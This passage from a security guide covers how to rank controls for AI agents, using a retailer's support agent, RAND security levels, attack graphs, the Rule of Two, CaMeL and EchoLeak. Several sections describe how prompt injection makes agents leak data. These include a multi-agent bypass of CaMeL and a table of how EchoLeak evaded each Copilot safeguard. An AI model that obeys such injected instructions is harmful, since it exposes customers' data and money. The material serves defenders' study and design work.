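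RAND also chose to focus on weights because they are easier to protect than the alternatives. They take up terabytes, so a developer can notice or prevent copying, and most people who use a model never need to read its weights. An engineer, by contrast, can memorise the architecture. Ease of protection is a good reason to start with the weights, but it has no bearing on their value. A team that confuses the two may call an asset a crown jewel because it knows how to protect it.

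Based on the literature and interviews with more than 30 experts, RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. The experts helped to rate how feasible each attack is for five classes of attacker. Eight of the attacks are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class:

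| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through restricted interfaces, two independent layers of security |
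| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it stops. RAND usually advises completing one level before investing in the next, apart from measures that take years to prepare. This gives developers an order for large batches of controls, but not for the controls within each batch. The experts agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which contribute most to security. They also disagreed about the top levels, with some thinking that SL3 would keep out every attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

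The levels cover only the theft of weights, not poisoned training data or prompt injection that doesn't lead to code execution. For general security, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives developers a more familiar starting point, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53.

Work since then has extended RAND's approach to other assets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft from a non-profit task force that aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It is an overlay on SP 800-53 and concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as buildings and hardware. Its critical assets include research and software, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use to imitate the model. The weights still get the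 strictest protection. They are kept in enclaves within an isolated network, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent their theft even if other measures fail.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies the five levels to the techniques that make models better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. These insights are in code, chat messages and researchers' memories, and the report identifies 44 ways to obtain them. It warns that developers might not be able to rely on guarding just a few crown jewels. It mainly recommends compartmentalising insights so that fewer people and devices hold each one. The report leaves developers to decide which insights to protect and which level to aim for. A developer could,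 for example, aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

Views on feasibility have also changed. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not currently possible, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) claims that SL5 facilities for running trained models can be built today with proven technology. Their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would suit a defence ministry better than a public chatbot. The claim rests on a design, and RAND recommends building prototypes next.

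### The jewels of a support agent

The retailer's crown jewels are the data the agent can reach, the credential it uses and its authority to act. The model is less critical. The retailer rents it, so theft of the weights would mainly hurt the vendor, and staff can answer e-mails by hand if the model is unavailable for a day.

| Asset | If unavailable | If copied | If altered or misused |
|---|---|---|---|
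| Customer records | Orders and complaints stop | Privacy fails | Goods and refunds go to the wrong people |
| Service account's credential | Staff work by hand | A thief can do whatever the agent can | Privacy and refunds both fail |
| Authority to issue refunds | Staff pay by hand | Not applicable | Money goes to fraudsters |
| Returns-policy documents | Staff work from memory | No harm, since they are public | The agent makes wrong decisions |
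| Rented model | Staff answer by hand | No direct harm to the retailer | Depends on the agent's tools |

The authority to issue refunds is easy to overlook because it exists only as a permission on the service account, not as a device or a file. A secure vault protects the credential, which is another crown jewel, well but does nothing against prompt injection, since the attacker never needs to see the credential.

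The retailer can use the AI Defense Matrix to look for assets it has forgotten. The matrix, from Zeltser and Yu's *The AI Defense Matrix*, lists eight classes of AI assets against the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The class names below are from Zeltser's newer wording in *Making Sense of Security for AI*.

| Asset class | What it might include for the support agent |
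|---|---|
| AI-workload platforms | The software that runs the retrieval store |
| AI coding and orchestration tools | The agent's framework, standing instructions and plug-ins |
| AI-generated code | Any refund code that an AI tool wrote |
| AI traffic | Prompts and tool calls, and the gateway that carries them |
| AI model | The rented model |
| Training data | Past e-mails, if the retailer uses them to adjust the model |
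| Runtime AI data | Incoming e-mails, policy documents and the agent's memory |
| AI agent identities | The service account, its credential and its permissions |

Zeltser and Yu's AI matrix has no separate class for customer records, because it includes an asset class only if defending it requires something specific to AI, and ordinary database security covers an order database. They refer such assets to Yu's older Cyber Defense Matrix. A retailer that used only the AI matrix could therefore miss its most valuable asset. The AI matrix also leaves out people, whereas RAND's baseline controls treat "human talent", meaning everyone with privileged access, as one of four core elements to protect. For the retailer, this would include the administrator who can widen the service account's permissions.

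The matrix doesn't rank its rows. The team marks each of the 48 cells as covered, partial or absent and then addresses the gaps according to its own priorities. If the retailer can't detect poisoned training data or misuse of the service account, both cells are marked absent. The first gap hardly matters if the retailer doesn't train models, but the second concerns a crown jewel. It is therefore better to do the Crown Jewels Analysis first and then use the matrix to check for omissions.

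### How a control earns credit

Under this criterion, a control's credit depends on how directly it guards a jewel and whether anything else guards the same one. The table rates four controls for the support agent, before the retailer has installed any of them.

| Control | How directly it guards a jewel | What else guards the jewel | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling on refunds | Applies to every refund | Nothing | High |
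| Query that returns only the sender's records | Applies to every lookup by the agent | Nothing | High |
| Injection filter | Stops some hostile e-mails before the agent reads them | Nothing yet | Medium |
| Encryption of the database's disk | Stops a thief who takes the disk | The data centre's locks and guards | Low |

"Directly" here means between the attacker and the harm. Disk encryption acts on the customer records themselves, but the database decrypts them for the service account, so encryption doesn't stop an injected e-mail from leaking them. Once the ceiling and the narrower query are in place, the filter becomes a backup and gets less credit.

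A second control on a crown jewel still deserves some credit, because any control can fail. RAND's levels require two, four and then eight independent layers for model weights, which only makes sense if extra layers add value. But the second control deserves little credit if it isn't independent of the first. For example, two filters trained on similar attacks will probably miss the same e-mails. Human approval of large refunds deserves more credit than a second filter, because it fails in different ways.

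The team also has to check what else protects the crown jewel against the same kind of attack. RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, an attacker can still steal well-guarded weights if the developer has left a less secure copy elsewhere.

### Objections to ranking by crown jewels

Attackers often get in through assets that nobody would list as crown jewels. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch was available. A team that protected only its listed assets would overlook entry points like this one.

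The best reply is to give such assets a derived value, which comes from the jewels they lead to:

*derived value = harm from losing the jewel × chance of reaching it from this asset*

Suppose the retailer has an old test server that would cost $2,000 to replace, and it holds a forgotten copy of the service account's credential. In the earlier example, a thief with that credential would do $1,000,000 of harm. If an intruder on the server has a 50% chance of finding and using the credential, the server's derived value is $500,000. Deleting the copy takes a few minutes and removes nearly all of that value. With the narrower service account, the thief would do only $400,000 of harm, so the server's derived value would drop to $200,000 even if the copy stayed on the server.

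Derived value extends the logic of Crown Jewels Analysis, in which an asset matters only because of the objectives that depend on it. No objective depends on the test server, however, so an analysis based on what the business needs would never reach it. Derived value is only a partial reply, because the retailer still needs an inventory to know that the server exists, and has to know how an attacker could get from it to the credential, which an attack graph can show. The 50% is also a guess. If an asset leads to several jewels through the same account, the team should estimate the combined harm once to avoid counting the same loss repeatedly.

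Owners tend to rate their own systems as crown jewels because this brings them money and attention. If 60 of 100 assets are labelled crown jewels, the list is useless for ranking. Fitzpatrick's scoring makes this inflation somewhat harder. An owner who claims a score of 95 has to name an objective that would fail and explain why no workaround would save it. Because the weights of the objectives add up to 1, managers can't raise one weight without lowering another.

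A cap on the list is cruder but probably more effective. The retailer might allow five jewels, so that anyone who wants to add a sixth must argue for removing another. The number is arbitrary, and the sixth asset may be almost as valuable as the fifth, but the sixth can still get protection under the other criteria. Assets with only derived value should go on a separate list, under the jewel they lead to, because otherwise they would soon fill the main list. A cap suits the retailer better than a large AI developer, whose insights are spread among hundreds of people.

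An asset's value can also change from one day to the next, particularly for agents. If the retailer gives the support agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, an attacker can use it to redirect parcels. The service account and everything that gives access to it become more valuable, although the model, the credential and the server have not changed. With only an annual review, the ranking could stay out of date for months.

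The retailer should therefore review the list whenever the agent gains a tool, a data source, a permission or a long-term memory. The team only has to rescore the branch that changed. Developers face a similar problem when a new model is more capable than the last, and the draft from Thiergart and colleagues reserves SL5 protection for models that pass a capability threshold set by the developer. Such reviews depend on somebody noticing the change. A vendor can add a function to a plug-in without the retailer asking, so the team also needs to regularly compare the agent's current tools and permissions with the last reviewed list.

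## Breaking several attack paths at once

To put a derived value on an old test server, the retailer has to know how an intruder could get from that server to the credential. An attack graph is a diagram of all known routes like this, called attack paths, with shared steps drawn once. A team can use the graph to rank controls by how many paths each one breaks.

The result can differ sharply from a ranking by severity. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) models two computers behind a firewall, one of which runs a database. An imaginary intruder has four kinds of attack. The most powerful one exploits remote-login software and gives an outsider full control of a computer at once. The three weaker ones make a computer trust outsiders through its file-transfer service, log in through that trust, and turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. The intruder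 can take over the database computer without the most powerful attack, but needs all three of the weaker ones. Fixing the most severe flaw first would therefore leave the database open to attack, although the intruder could no longer reach it without setting off an alarm.

Each of the three modest attacks is a choke point, a step that many attack paths share. In this case every path includes all three, so blocking any one of them would have protected the database.

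### AND steps and OR steps

At an AND step in an attack graph, the attacker has to meet every condition, so the defender can block the step by removing whichever condition is easiest to remove. The file-transfer attack is an AND step because it needs, among other things, a home directory that outsiders can write to and a command shell for the file-transfer user. At an OR step, any one condition is enough for the attacker, so the defender has to remove them all.

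Attacks on the support agent involve both AND and OR steps. An injected instruction can leak customer records only if hostile text reaches the model, the service account can read the records, and the agent has a way to send them out. This is an AND step because all three conditions are required. Getting hostile text to the model is an OR step because either an e-mail or a poisoned policy document can carry it. Screening e-mails doesn't stop an attack through a document, but removing the agent's way to send records out prevents the leak in both cases.

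### Finding the cheapest cut

A cut set is a set of controls that together block every known path to a target. If each control closes exactly one connection, a computer can quickly find the cheapest cut set, even in a large graph. Suppose the retailer has worked out the cost of closing each connection on the way to its customer database. The numbers are invented.

| Connection | Cost of closing it |
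|---|---|
| Internet to test server | 4 |
| Internet to staff laptop | 3 |
| Test server to credential store | 1 |
| Staff laptop to credential store | 5 |
| Credential store to customer database | 6 |

The standard method treats each connection as a pipe whose capacity is the cost of closing it, then calculates the most water that could flow from the internet to the database. At most 1 unit can get through the test server and 3 through the laptop, so the maximum flow is 4. By a theorem from the 1950s, the maximum flow always equals the cost of the minimum cut, which is the cheapest set of connections whose closure blocks every path. Here, the minimum cut consists of the connection from the test server to the store (1) and the one from the internet to the laptop (3).

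The connection from the store to the database is a choke point because both paths use it, but closing it would cost 6. Choke points are good places to look for controls, but they aren't always the cheapest connections to close.

Companies that sell attack-path mapping often advertise that only a small share of weaknesses sits on choke points. Such percentages warrant caution because they depend on whose networks the vendor mapped and which weaknesses it counted, and because a low percentage makes the map look more valuable. In the small network that Jha and colleagues modelled, three of the four kinds of attack were choke points.

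### When one control blocks many steps

Real controls often block several steps at once. For example, narrowing a service account's permissions affects every path that uses the account. The pipe method doesn't work in these cases because the cost of closing one connection depends on which others the same control closes. The same problem arises when AND steps share a condition.

To block every path, the team lists the controls that would block each one, then looks for the smallest set of controls that includes at least one from every list. This is the minimum hitting set problem. Jha and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of attack steps to remove is equivalent to it, and choosing the fewest controls that remove those steps is also a hitting set problem. Both are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt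 one exists.

The greedy method is a simple way to approximate the smallest set of controls that blocks every path. The team picks the control that blocks the most remaining paths, crosses those paths off, and repeats until none are left. Suppose there are six paths. Control A blocks paths 1, 2 and 3, control B blocks 4, 5 and 6, and control C blocks 2, 3, 4 and 5. The team picks C first, and then needs both A and B to block paths 1 and 6. It ends up with three controls, although A and B alone would have been enough.

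The greedy method can't go wrong without limit, however. It never needs more than *H(d)* times as many controls as the smallest possible set:

*H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d*

Here *d* is the largest number of paths that any one control blocks. If *d* is 4, as in the example, the greedy set is at most 2.08 times the size of the smallest possible set, and if *d* is 100, at most 5.2 times. The usual result is probably much better than these worst cases. When controls differ in cost, the team can pick the one that blocks the most remaining paths per unit of cost at each step, and the same limit then applies to the total cost.

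Later research has mostly refined the approximations. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing built a toolkit that applies textbook methods of this kind. *FASHION* (2019) describes a program that designs the network itself, searching for a layout that makes the attacker's most effective path as weak as possible. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) reviews this research and still describes the hardening problems as often intractable.

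This difficulty hardly matters for a retailer with 12 candidate controls, because a computer can test all 4,096 combinations. For each one, it only has to delete the steps that the controls block and check whether the attacker can still reach the target. With 40 controls there would be over a trillion combinations, so the team would need the greedy method or something like it.

The size of the graph is a bigger obstacle. When Jha and colleagues added two computers, four kinds of attack, several flaws and some firewall options to their example, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, which is too many to check by eye. A small team should draw one graph for each crown jewel and leave out detail that no candidate control would change.

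### Four paths to a bulk export

The following example is invented. The retailer wants to prevent a bulk export of its customer records, and it has found four independent paths:

- A malicious e-mail makes the agent upload the records to the attacker's server.
- A poisoned document in the retrieval store does the same.
- Somebody finds a leaked access token (the service account's credential) and downloads the records from elsewhere.
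- A compromised software package copies the token and sends it to the attacker, who uses it in the same way.

The retailer is considering three controls. An outbound allowlist restricts the agent to approved destinations. Short-lived tokens bound to the workload work only briefly and only from the agent's own program. The third, like the narrower service account in the expected-loss example, limits the agent's access to data about the customer whose ticket is open.

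| Path | Chance per year | Outbound allowlist | Bound tokens | Open-ticket limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious e-mail | 20% | Blocks | No effect | Blocks |
| Poisoned document | 10% | Blocks | No effect | Blocks |
| Leaked token | 10% | No effect | Blocks | Blocks |
| Compromised package | 5% | No effect | Blocks | Blocks |

To find the chance of at least one bulk export in a year, the team multiplies the chances that each path fails and subtracts the result from 1. Without any of the controls, this gives 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95), or 38.4%.

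| Controls in place | Cost | Chance of a bulk export |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.4% |
| Outbound allowlist | 2 | 14.5% |
| Bound tokens | 3 | 28.0% |
| Allowlist and bound tokens | 5 | 0% |
| Open-ticket limit | 8 | 0% |

The cheapest way to block all four paths is to combine the allowlist with the bound tokens, at a cost of 5. A greedy method that ignored cost would choose the open-ticket limit, which blocks all four on its own but costs 8. The smallest set of controls can therefore differ from the cheapest, so a team has to decide which it wants before it starts.

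If the retailer can add only one control this quarter, the allowlist should come first, because it removes 23.9 percentage points at a cost of 2. The tokens alone would remove only 10.4 points, but once the allowlist is in place they remove the remaining 14.5. An attacker needs only one open path, so a control that closes the last ones is worth more than its effect alone suggests. The two controls make each other more useful because they act on different paths. In the expected-loss example, by contrast, the filter lost value once the narrower account was in place, because both acted on the same threats.

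An input filter can't complete a cut, because it only makes the first two paths less likely. If it stops 90% of injections, the chance of a bulk export falls to 17.0%. If it stops 30%, the chance is still 31.6%. Assuming 30% is not especially pessimistic. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports a 71% success rate for automated adaptive attacks against PIGuard, in a chart reproduced by Willison (2025) in *Prompt injection*. Even a perfect filter would protect against a bulk export no better than the allowlist does, and once the allowlist is in place, the filter adds no further protection against that loss.

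### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most teams that run agents have no attack graph, but Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a shortcut for one common attack. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he writes that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attack is an AND step that needs all three conditions, so removing any one of them cuts the path.

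Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by stopping the assistant from sending data out. That was probably the easiest condition to remove, since an assistant that can't read private data or outside text isn't much use. But users can undo such a fix by connecting tools from different sources, because one tool may provide access to private data and another may be able to send it out. In one attack, GitHub's official connector for agents met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public messages, open private code and publish the result.

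The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An injected e-mail that obtains a refund needs no private data and sends none out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
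- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something in another system, such as issuing a refund. An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, usually in the form of human approval. The idea comes partly from browser security, where Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

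Meta's main example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. The developer can restrict it to e-mails from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or let it send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked. An agent's permissions may also change during a session. For example, it could search the web and then open internal systems, if it loses the ability to communicate externally at that point. The switch has to be one-way, presumably because hostile text from the web may still be in the model's context.

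Willison likes the rule but objects to it permitting A and C together, because an agent with both can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, for example in a sandbox. Meta also changed its diagram's label for that pair from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on somebody classifying every system correctly. A retailer that counted only customer data as sensitive could remove the agent's access to records, leave it the refund tool, and wrongly conclude that it had followed the rule.

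The support agent has all three properties, and it can't give up A because its job is to read customers' e-mails. Requiring a person to approve every reply would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. The best option is to shrink B with the open-ticket limit and an identity check, so that little data can leak through its replies. On a strict reading, B is still present, and for refunds that reading is right, so the retailer still needs the refund ceiling and human approval for any refund above it.

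The Rule of Two is a good test of whether a control breaks an attack path or only makes an attack less likely. A filter only makes an attack less likely, because some untrustworthy inputs can still get through. The rule doesn't account for costs, so it can't be used to decide which of the three properties to remove, and Meta warns that it does not replace least privilege. A design that satisfies the rule can also fail if users approve warnings without reading them.

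### CaMeL

Removing one of the three properties usually makes an agent less useful. CaMeL, which Willison (2025) discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, is a design from Google DeepMind that tries to keep all three and cut the path between untrusted text and the agent's choice of actions. It divides the agent into two language models and an ordinary program:

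1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order.
2. When the program needs to understand untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, it can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it.

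An injected instruction can fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value. The value may determine which existing branch of the program runs, such as "refund" or "no refund", but it can't add a step. CaMeL has been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. According to the summary in a later study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), it substantially outperformed defences such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

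Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. In their test, a user asked an orchestrating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A second agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to also send the data to an outside address. Both agents treated the database text as untrusted and followed their programs. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, wrote an extra e-mail into its program, and sent the data out.

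One solution is to give agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels. The extra protection made the agents less useful, but the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones.

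The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, whereas the attack on the applicant data was designed to exploit the gap between agents, and it worked. An attacker who knows about such a gap will aim for it. The same study also shows that protecting each agent separately has some value. Another attack used public data to try to make a database agent open a private database, and it failed in all five trials when each agent ran CaMeL. Five trials are very few, but the design gives a good reason to expect that result.

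CaMeL doesn't fit the support agent perfectly, because the customer's e-mail contains both the request and the untrusted data. The retailer could solve this by having its own staff write the request. The request might tell the agent to find out which service the customer wants, look up the order, apply the returns policy and reply. The quarantined model would read the e-mail and choose from a fixed list of services. The agent would then have no branch to follow if an e-mail asked for another customer's address.

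The attacker could still try to make the quarantined model return another customer's order number, so the retailer would also need a policy requiring the order to belong to the sender. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such policies, so their results measure only whether attackers could change the agents' plans. Staff would have to handle unusual requests, which is a real drawback. If the retailer can't rebuild its agent this way soon, the open-ticket limit gives customer records much of the same protection.

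### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a user's e-mails and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single e-mail could make Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published the attack in June under the name EchoLeak. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information.

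| Stage | Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside e-mail arrives with hidden instructions | A classifier for injected prompts | It read like an ordinary business request to a person |
| The user asks a question, and Copilot retrieves the e-mail with internal files | None that separated the two | Not needed |
| Copilot writes internal data into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links | It used a less common way of writing links |
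| The user's program loads the address as an image | A list of approved domains | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the address |

This is a clear case of the lethal trifecta, as Willison (2025) pointed out at the time. The attack had to get past three safeguards on the same path. Multiplying their failure rates makes them look much stronger than they are against attackers who can work on one safeguard at a time, as the researchers could. If each safeguard had independently stopped nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 1,000 would have succeeded. But once the researchers had found a wording, a link format and an approved service that worked, they could presumably reuse the same combination.

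Reddy and Gujral compare which controls would have stopped which stage of EchoLeak. They expect a strict list of approved image sources, or a proxy that fetches only signed addresses, to stop the automatic leak at the last stage. They don't expect separating trusted from untrusted text to stop it at that stage, but they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses e-mails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Such a rule would not prevent an image from loading, but it would keep out the hostile e-mail that puts internal data into the image's address. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so these are expectations based on how the controls work.

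The rule about unknown senders blocks the attack earlier and works for every route by which data can leave, including routes nobody has found yet. It also makes Copilot worse at ordinary tasks, such as comparing a new customer's e-mail with an internal price list. Controls on outgoing data interfere less with the user's work, but they have to cover every route. Microsoft already had a list of approved domains, but one service on the list would fetch any address it was given.

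A sensible order would be to block the routes out first, since this is fairly cheap, and then keep outside e-mails away from the most sensitive files. The retailer should also check its outbound allowlist for services that forward requests, because even one would leave attackers a way to get data out.

### Missing paths and attackers who change route

The 0% in the four-path example is only as reliable as the graph. Jha and colleagues' method finds every attack possible in their model of the network, but it can't find an attack that depends on something they left out.

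The retailer's graph leaves out at least two ways around the controls. First, the support agent replies to customers, and an attacker can be a customer. If replies can be long enough to hold many records, a malicious e-mail can make the agent send the records to an address that the allowlist has to permit. Second, a compromised package runs inside the agent's own program, where the bound token still works. It could read the records there and send them out over its own connection, which the allowlist doesn't block if it applies only to the agent's tools. With these two paths open again, at 20% and 5%, the "cheapest cut" leaves a 24% chance of a bulk export.

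The open-ticket limit would still block both, as long as the database, not the agent's own code, enforces it. It protects the records themselves, so it matters less how the attacker got in or plans to get the data out. The extra cost of 3 is partly justified because the retailer no longer has to trust the graph. Even this control does nothing about a stolen administrator account or a copied backup, so the retailer should add those paths to the graph.

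Language models make attack graphs harder to draw. Jha and colleagues treat a computer as either having a flaw or not, but a language model may follow the instructions in a hostile e-mail only one time in twenty, and an update from the vendor can change that rate. A team therefore shouldn't delete a step from the graph just because test attacks failed. It is safer to assume that anything the model reads can lead to a call to any tool it has, and to remove a connection only where ordinary code blocks it. This makes the graph more pessimistic but quicker to draw, because nobody has to guess what the model might do.

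Attackers also react to controls. The example treats the four chances as fixed, but an attacker who finds that the agent can't upload files may start looking for a leaked token. If the allowlist raised the chance of that path from 10% to 18%, the total would be 22.1% instead of 14.5%, and the allowlist would have removed 16.3 percentage points instead of 23.9. Partial cuts therefore often reduce risk by less than first calculated. A complete cut avoids this problem if the graph is right, because attackers have no other known path to switch to.

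*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) studies attackers who can abandon a route after a failed attempt, try another and come back later. Finding such an attacker's best possible result is computationally hard when the graph mixes AND and OR steps, even if each control in a bundle allows at most two attempts. A small team can instead raise the chances of the remaining paths by hand, as in the example, and check whether its first choice of control stays the same. The team should also try the calculation without any increase, because many attackers will move on to an easier company.

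## Limiting the blast radius of a compromise

A team that has cut every attack path it knows about has probably still missed some. The fourth criterion therefore assumes that an attack has succeeded, and ranks controls by how much of the damage they prevent. A team can put a figure on the blast radius of each component:

*blast radius of a component = sum over all assets of (value of the asset × chance of reaching it from the component)*

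Suppose an attacker who compromises a plug-in is certain to reach an asset worth $50,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of reaching another worth $1,000,000. The plug-in's blast radius is $50,000 + $100,000, or $150,000. A control that removed the connection to the second asset would reduce it to $50,000.

Value here means the harm from losing the whole asset. An attacker whom somebody catches early may get only part of it, and some damage is reversible, so a fuller estimate needs two more factors:

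*expected damage = sum over all assets of (value × chance of reaching it × share affected before somebody stops the attack × share that is beyond recovery)*

How much an attack affects depends on how long it goes unnoticed and how long it then takes to stop. *SoK*, a survey of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), includes the time from detecting an attack to stopping it among five criteria for judging such systems. For example, if an alert arrives at midnight and the only person who can revoke the credential starts work at nine, the attack can continue for another nine hours.

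How much of the damage can be undone depends on the kind of harm. If the support agent deletes the customer database, last night's backup can restore nearly all of it, but a backup doesn't help if the agent sends the database to a stranger. If the agent pays refunds wrongly, the bank may be able to recall some of them.

### A stolen token

Suppose a thief steals the access token of the support agent's service account. The token never expires and gives access to all 200,000 customer records. At $5 of harm per record, the loss is $1,000,000. The retailer could instead issue tokens that last one hour and give access only to the records of customers with open tickets. If 40 customers have open tickets during that hour, the thief gets 40 records and the loss is $200. These limits make the blast radius 5,000 times smaller, even though they don't make the token harder to steal.

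The next table shows how much each of the two changes contributes if nobody notices the theft for 12 weeks, 40 new customers write in every hour, day and night, and the thief can download the whole database in less than an hour. All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Records the thief can open | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All records, no expiry | 200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| All records, one hour | 200,000 | $1,000,000 |
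| Open tickets, no expiry | About 80,000 | About $400,000 |
| Open tickets, one hour | 40 | $200 |

Shortening the lifetime saves nothing by itself, because an hour is long enough to copy everything. Narrowing the scope saves about $600,000 by itself, but the thief can still collect the record of each new customer who writes in. Once the scope is narrow, shortening the lifetime saves nearly all of the remaining $400,000. A team that tested each change separately would miss this saving and wrongly drop the shorter lifetime. The retailer should therefore narrow the scope first and shorten the lifetime next.

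A rate limit of 100 records an hour would also make the token's short lifetime useful, since a thief with a one-hour token could then take only 100 records. If the token never expired, the same limit would only stretch the theft over 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. That would give the retailer time to notice the theft, which helps only if somebody is watching for it.

Short-lived tokens can also protect less than their lifetime suggests. Many systems also issue a long-lived refresh token, which the program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who steals the refresh token can do the same. The retailer should ask how long a thief could keep getting access, which may be much longer than any one token lasts.

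### What determines an agent's reach

An AI agent can keep its access after the reason for granting it has gone. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* describes a hypothetical finance agent that reconciles invoices. The employee who set it up leaves the company, but the permission he granted stays active, so the agent can still read suppliers' bank details and contract terms. Nothing looks suspicious because its credential is valid and every request it makes is allowed.

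The article lists several things that determine an agent's reach. Most of them have a fairly obvious control:

| What determines the reach | Control | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read, change or delete | Fewer tools, with fewer functions each | A tool that reads orders but can't edit them |
| Scope of its permissions | Permissions that fit the current task | Records of customers with open tickets |
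| Who can send it input | Separate agents for public and internal work | The agent that reads public e-mail can't search staff files |
| Lifetime of its credentials | Credentials that expire quickly | A one-hour token |
| Ownership | A named person who reviews and revokes access | The head of customer service |
| Connected systems | Segmentation and sandboxing | No network route to the payroll system |

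Segmentation divides a network into parts that can't freely reach one another. Sandboxing runs a program in a closed environment, so that code the agent writes or downloads can't access the rest of the computer. The article also lists data sensitivity, which the retailer already knows from its list of crown jewels. It recommends starting with agents that combine sensitive data, broad permissions, outside exposure, long-lived credentials and unclear ownership.

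Like the refund ceiling, these limits belong in ordinary code rather than in the agent's standing instructions. Red Hat, a software company, recommends that each tool check for itself whether an action is authorised, so that the model can propose actions but never approve them. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that a component cannot limit its own blast radius. Mend.io has an interest in that conclusion because it sells products that check AI systems from the outside, but the reasoning seems sound.

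Spending needs its own limits because an attacker can run up costs without reaching any data. Long answers and multi-step reasoning are expensive, and one request to a system of agents can set off many others. If each agent calls five more, a single request leads to 780 further calls after four rounds, but 30 if the system stops after two. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing firm Citadelo, recommends hard spending caps and "circuit breakers" that stop such chains and loops. It also recommends basing cost limits on the amount of text the model processes rather than the number of requests, because some requests cost far more than others.

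However, a hard cap creates a new weakness, because an attacker can use up the day's budget and shut the support desk to everyone else for the rest of the day. The retailer therefore also needs a per-sender quota and staff who can take over when the agent stops.

The retailer has to prevent harm that it can't reverse, usually by requiring a person to approve the action first. Backups make deletion and tampering reversible, but they need to be stored where the agent's account can't write. Otherwise, one compromise could destroy both the data and the copy. Thapa and colleagues combine most of these measures in what they call "bounded deployment": narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation, a way to undo changes, and human approval.

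### The Salesloft Drift theft

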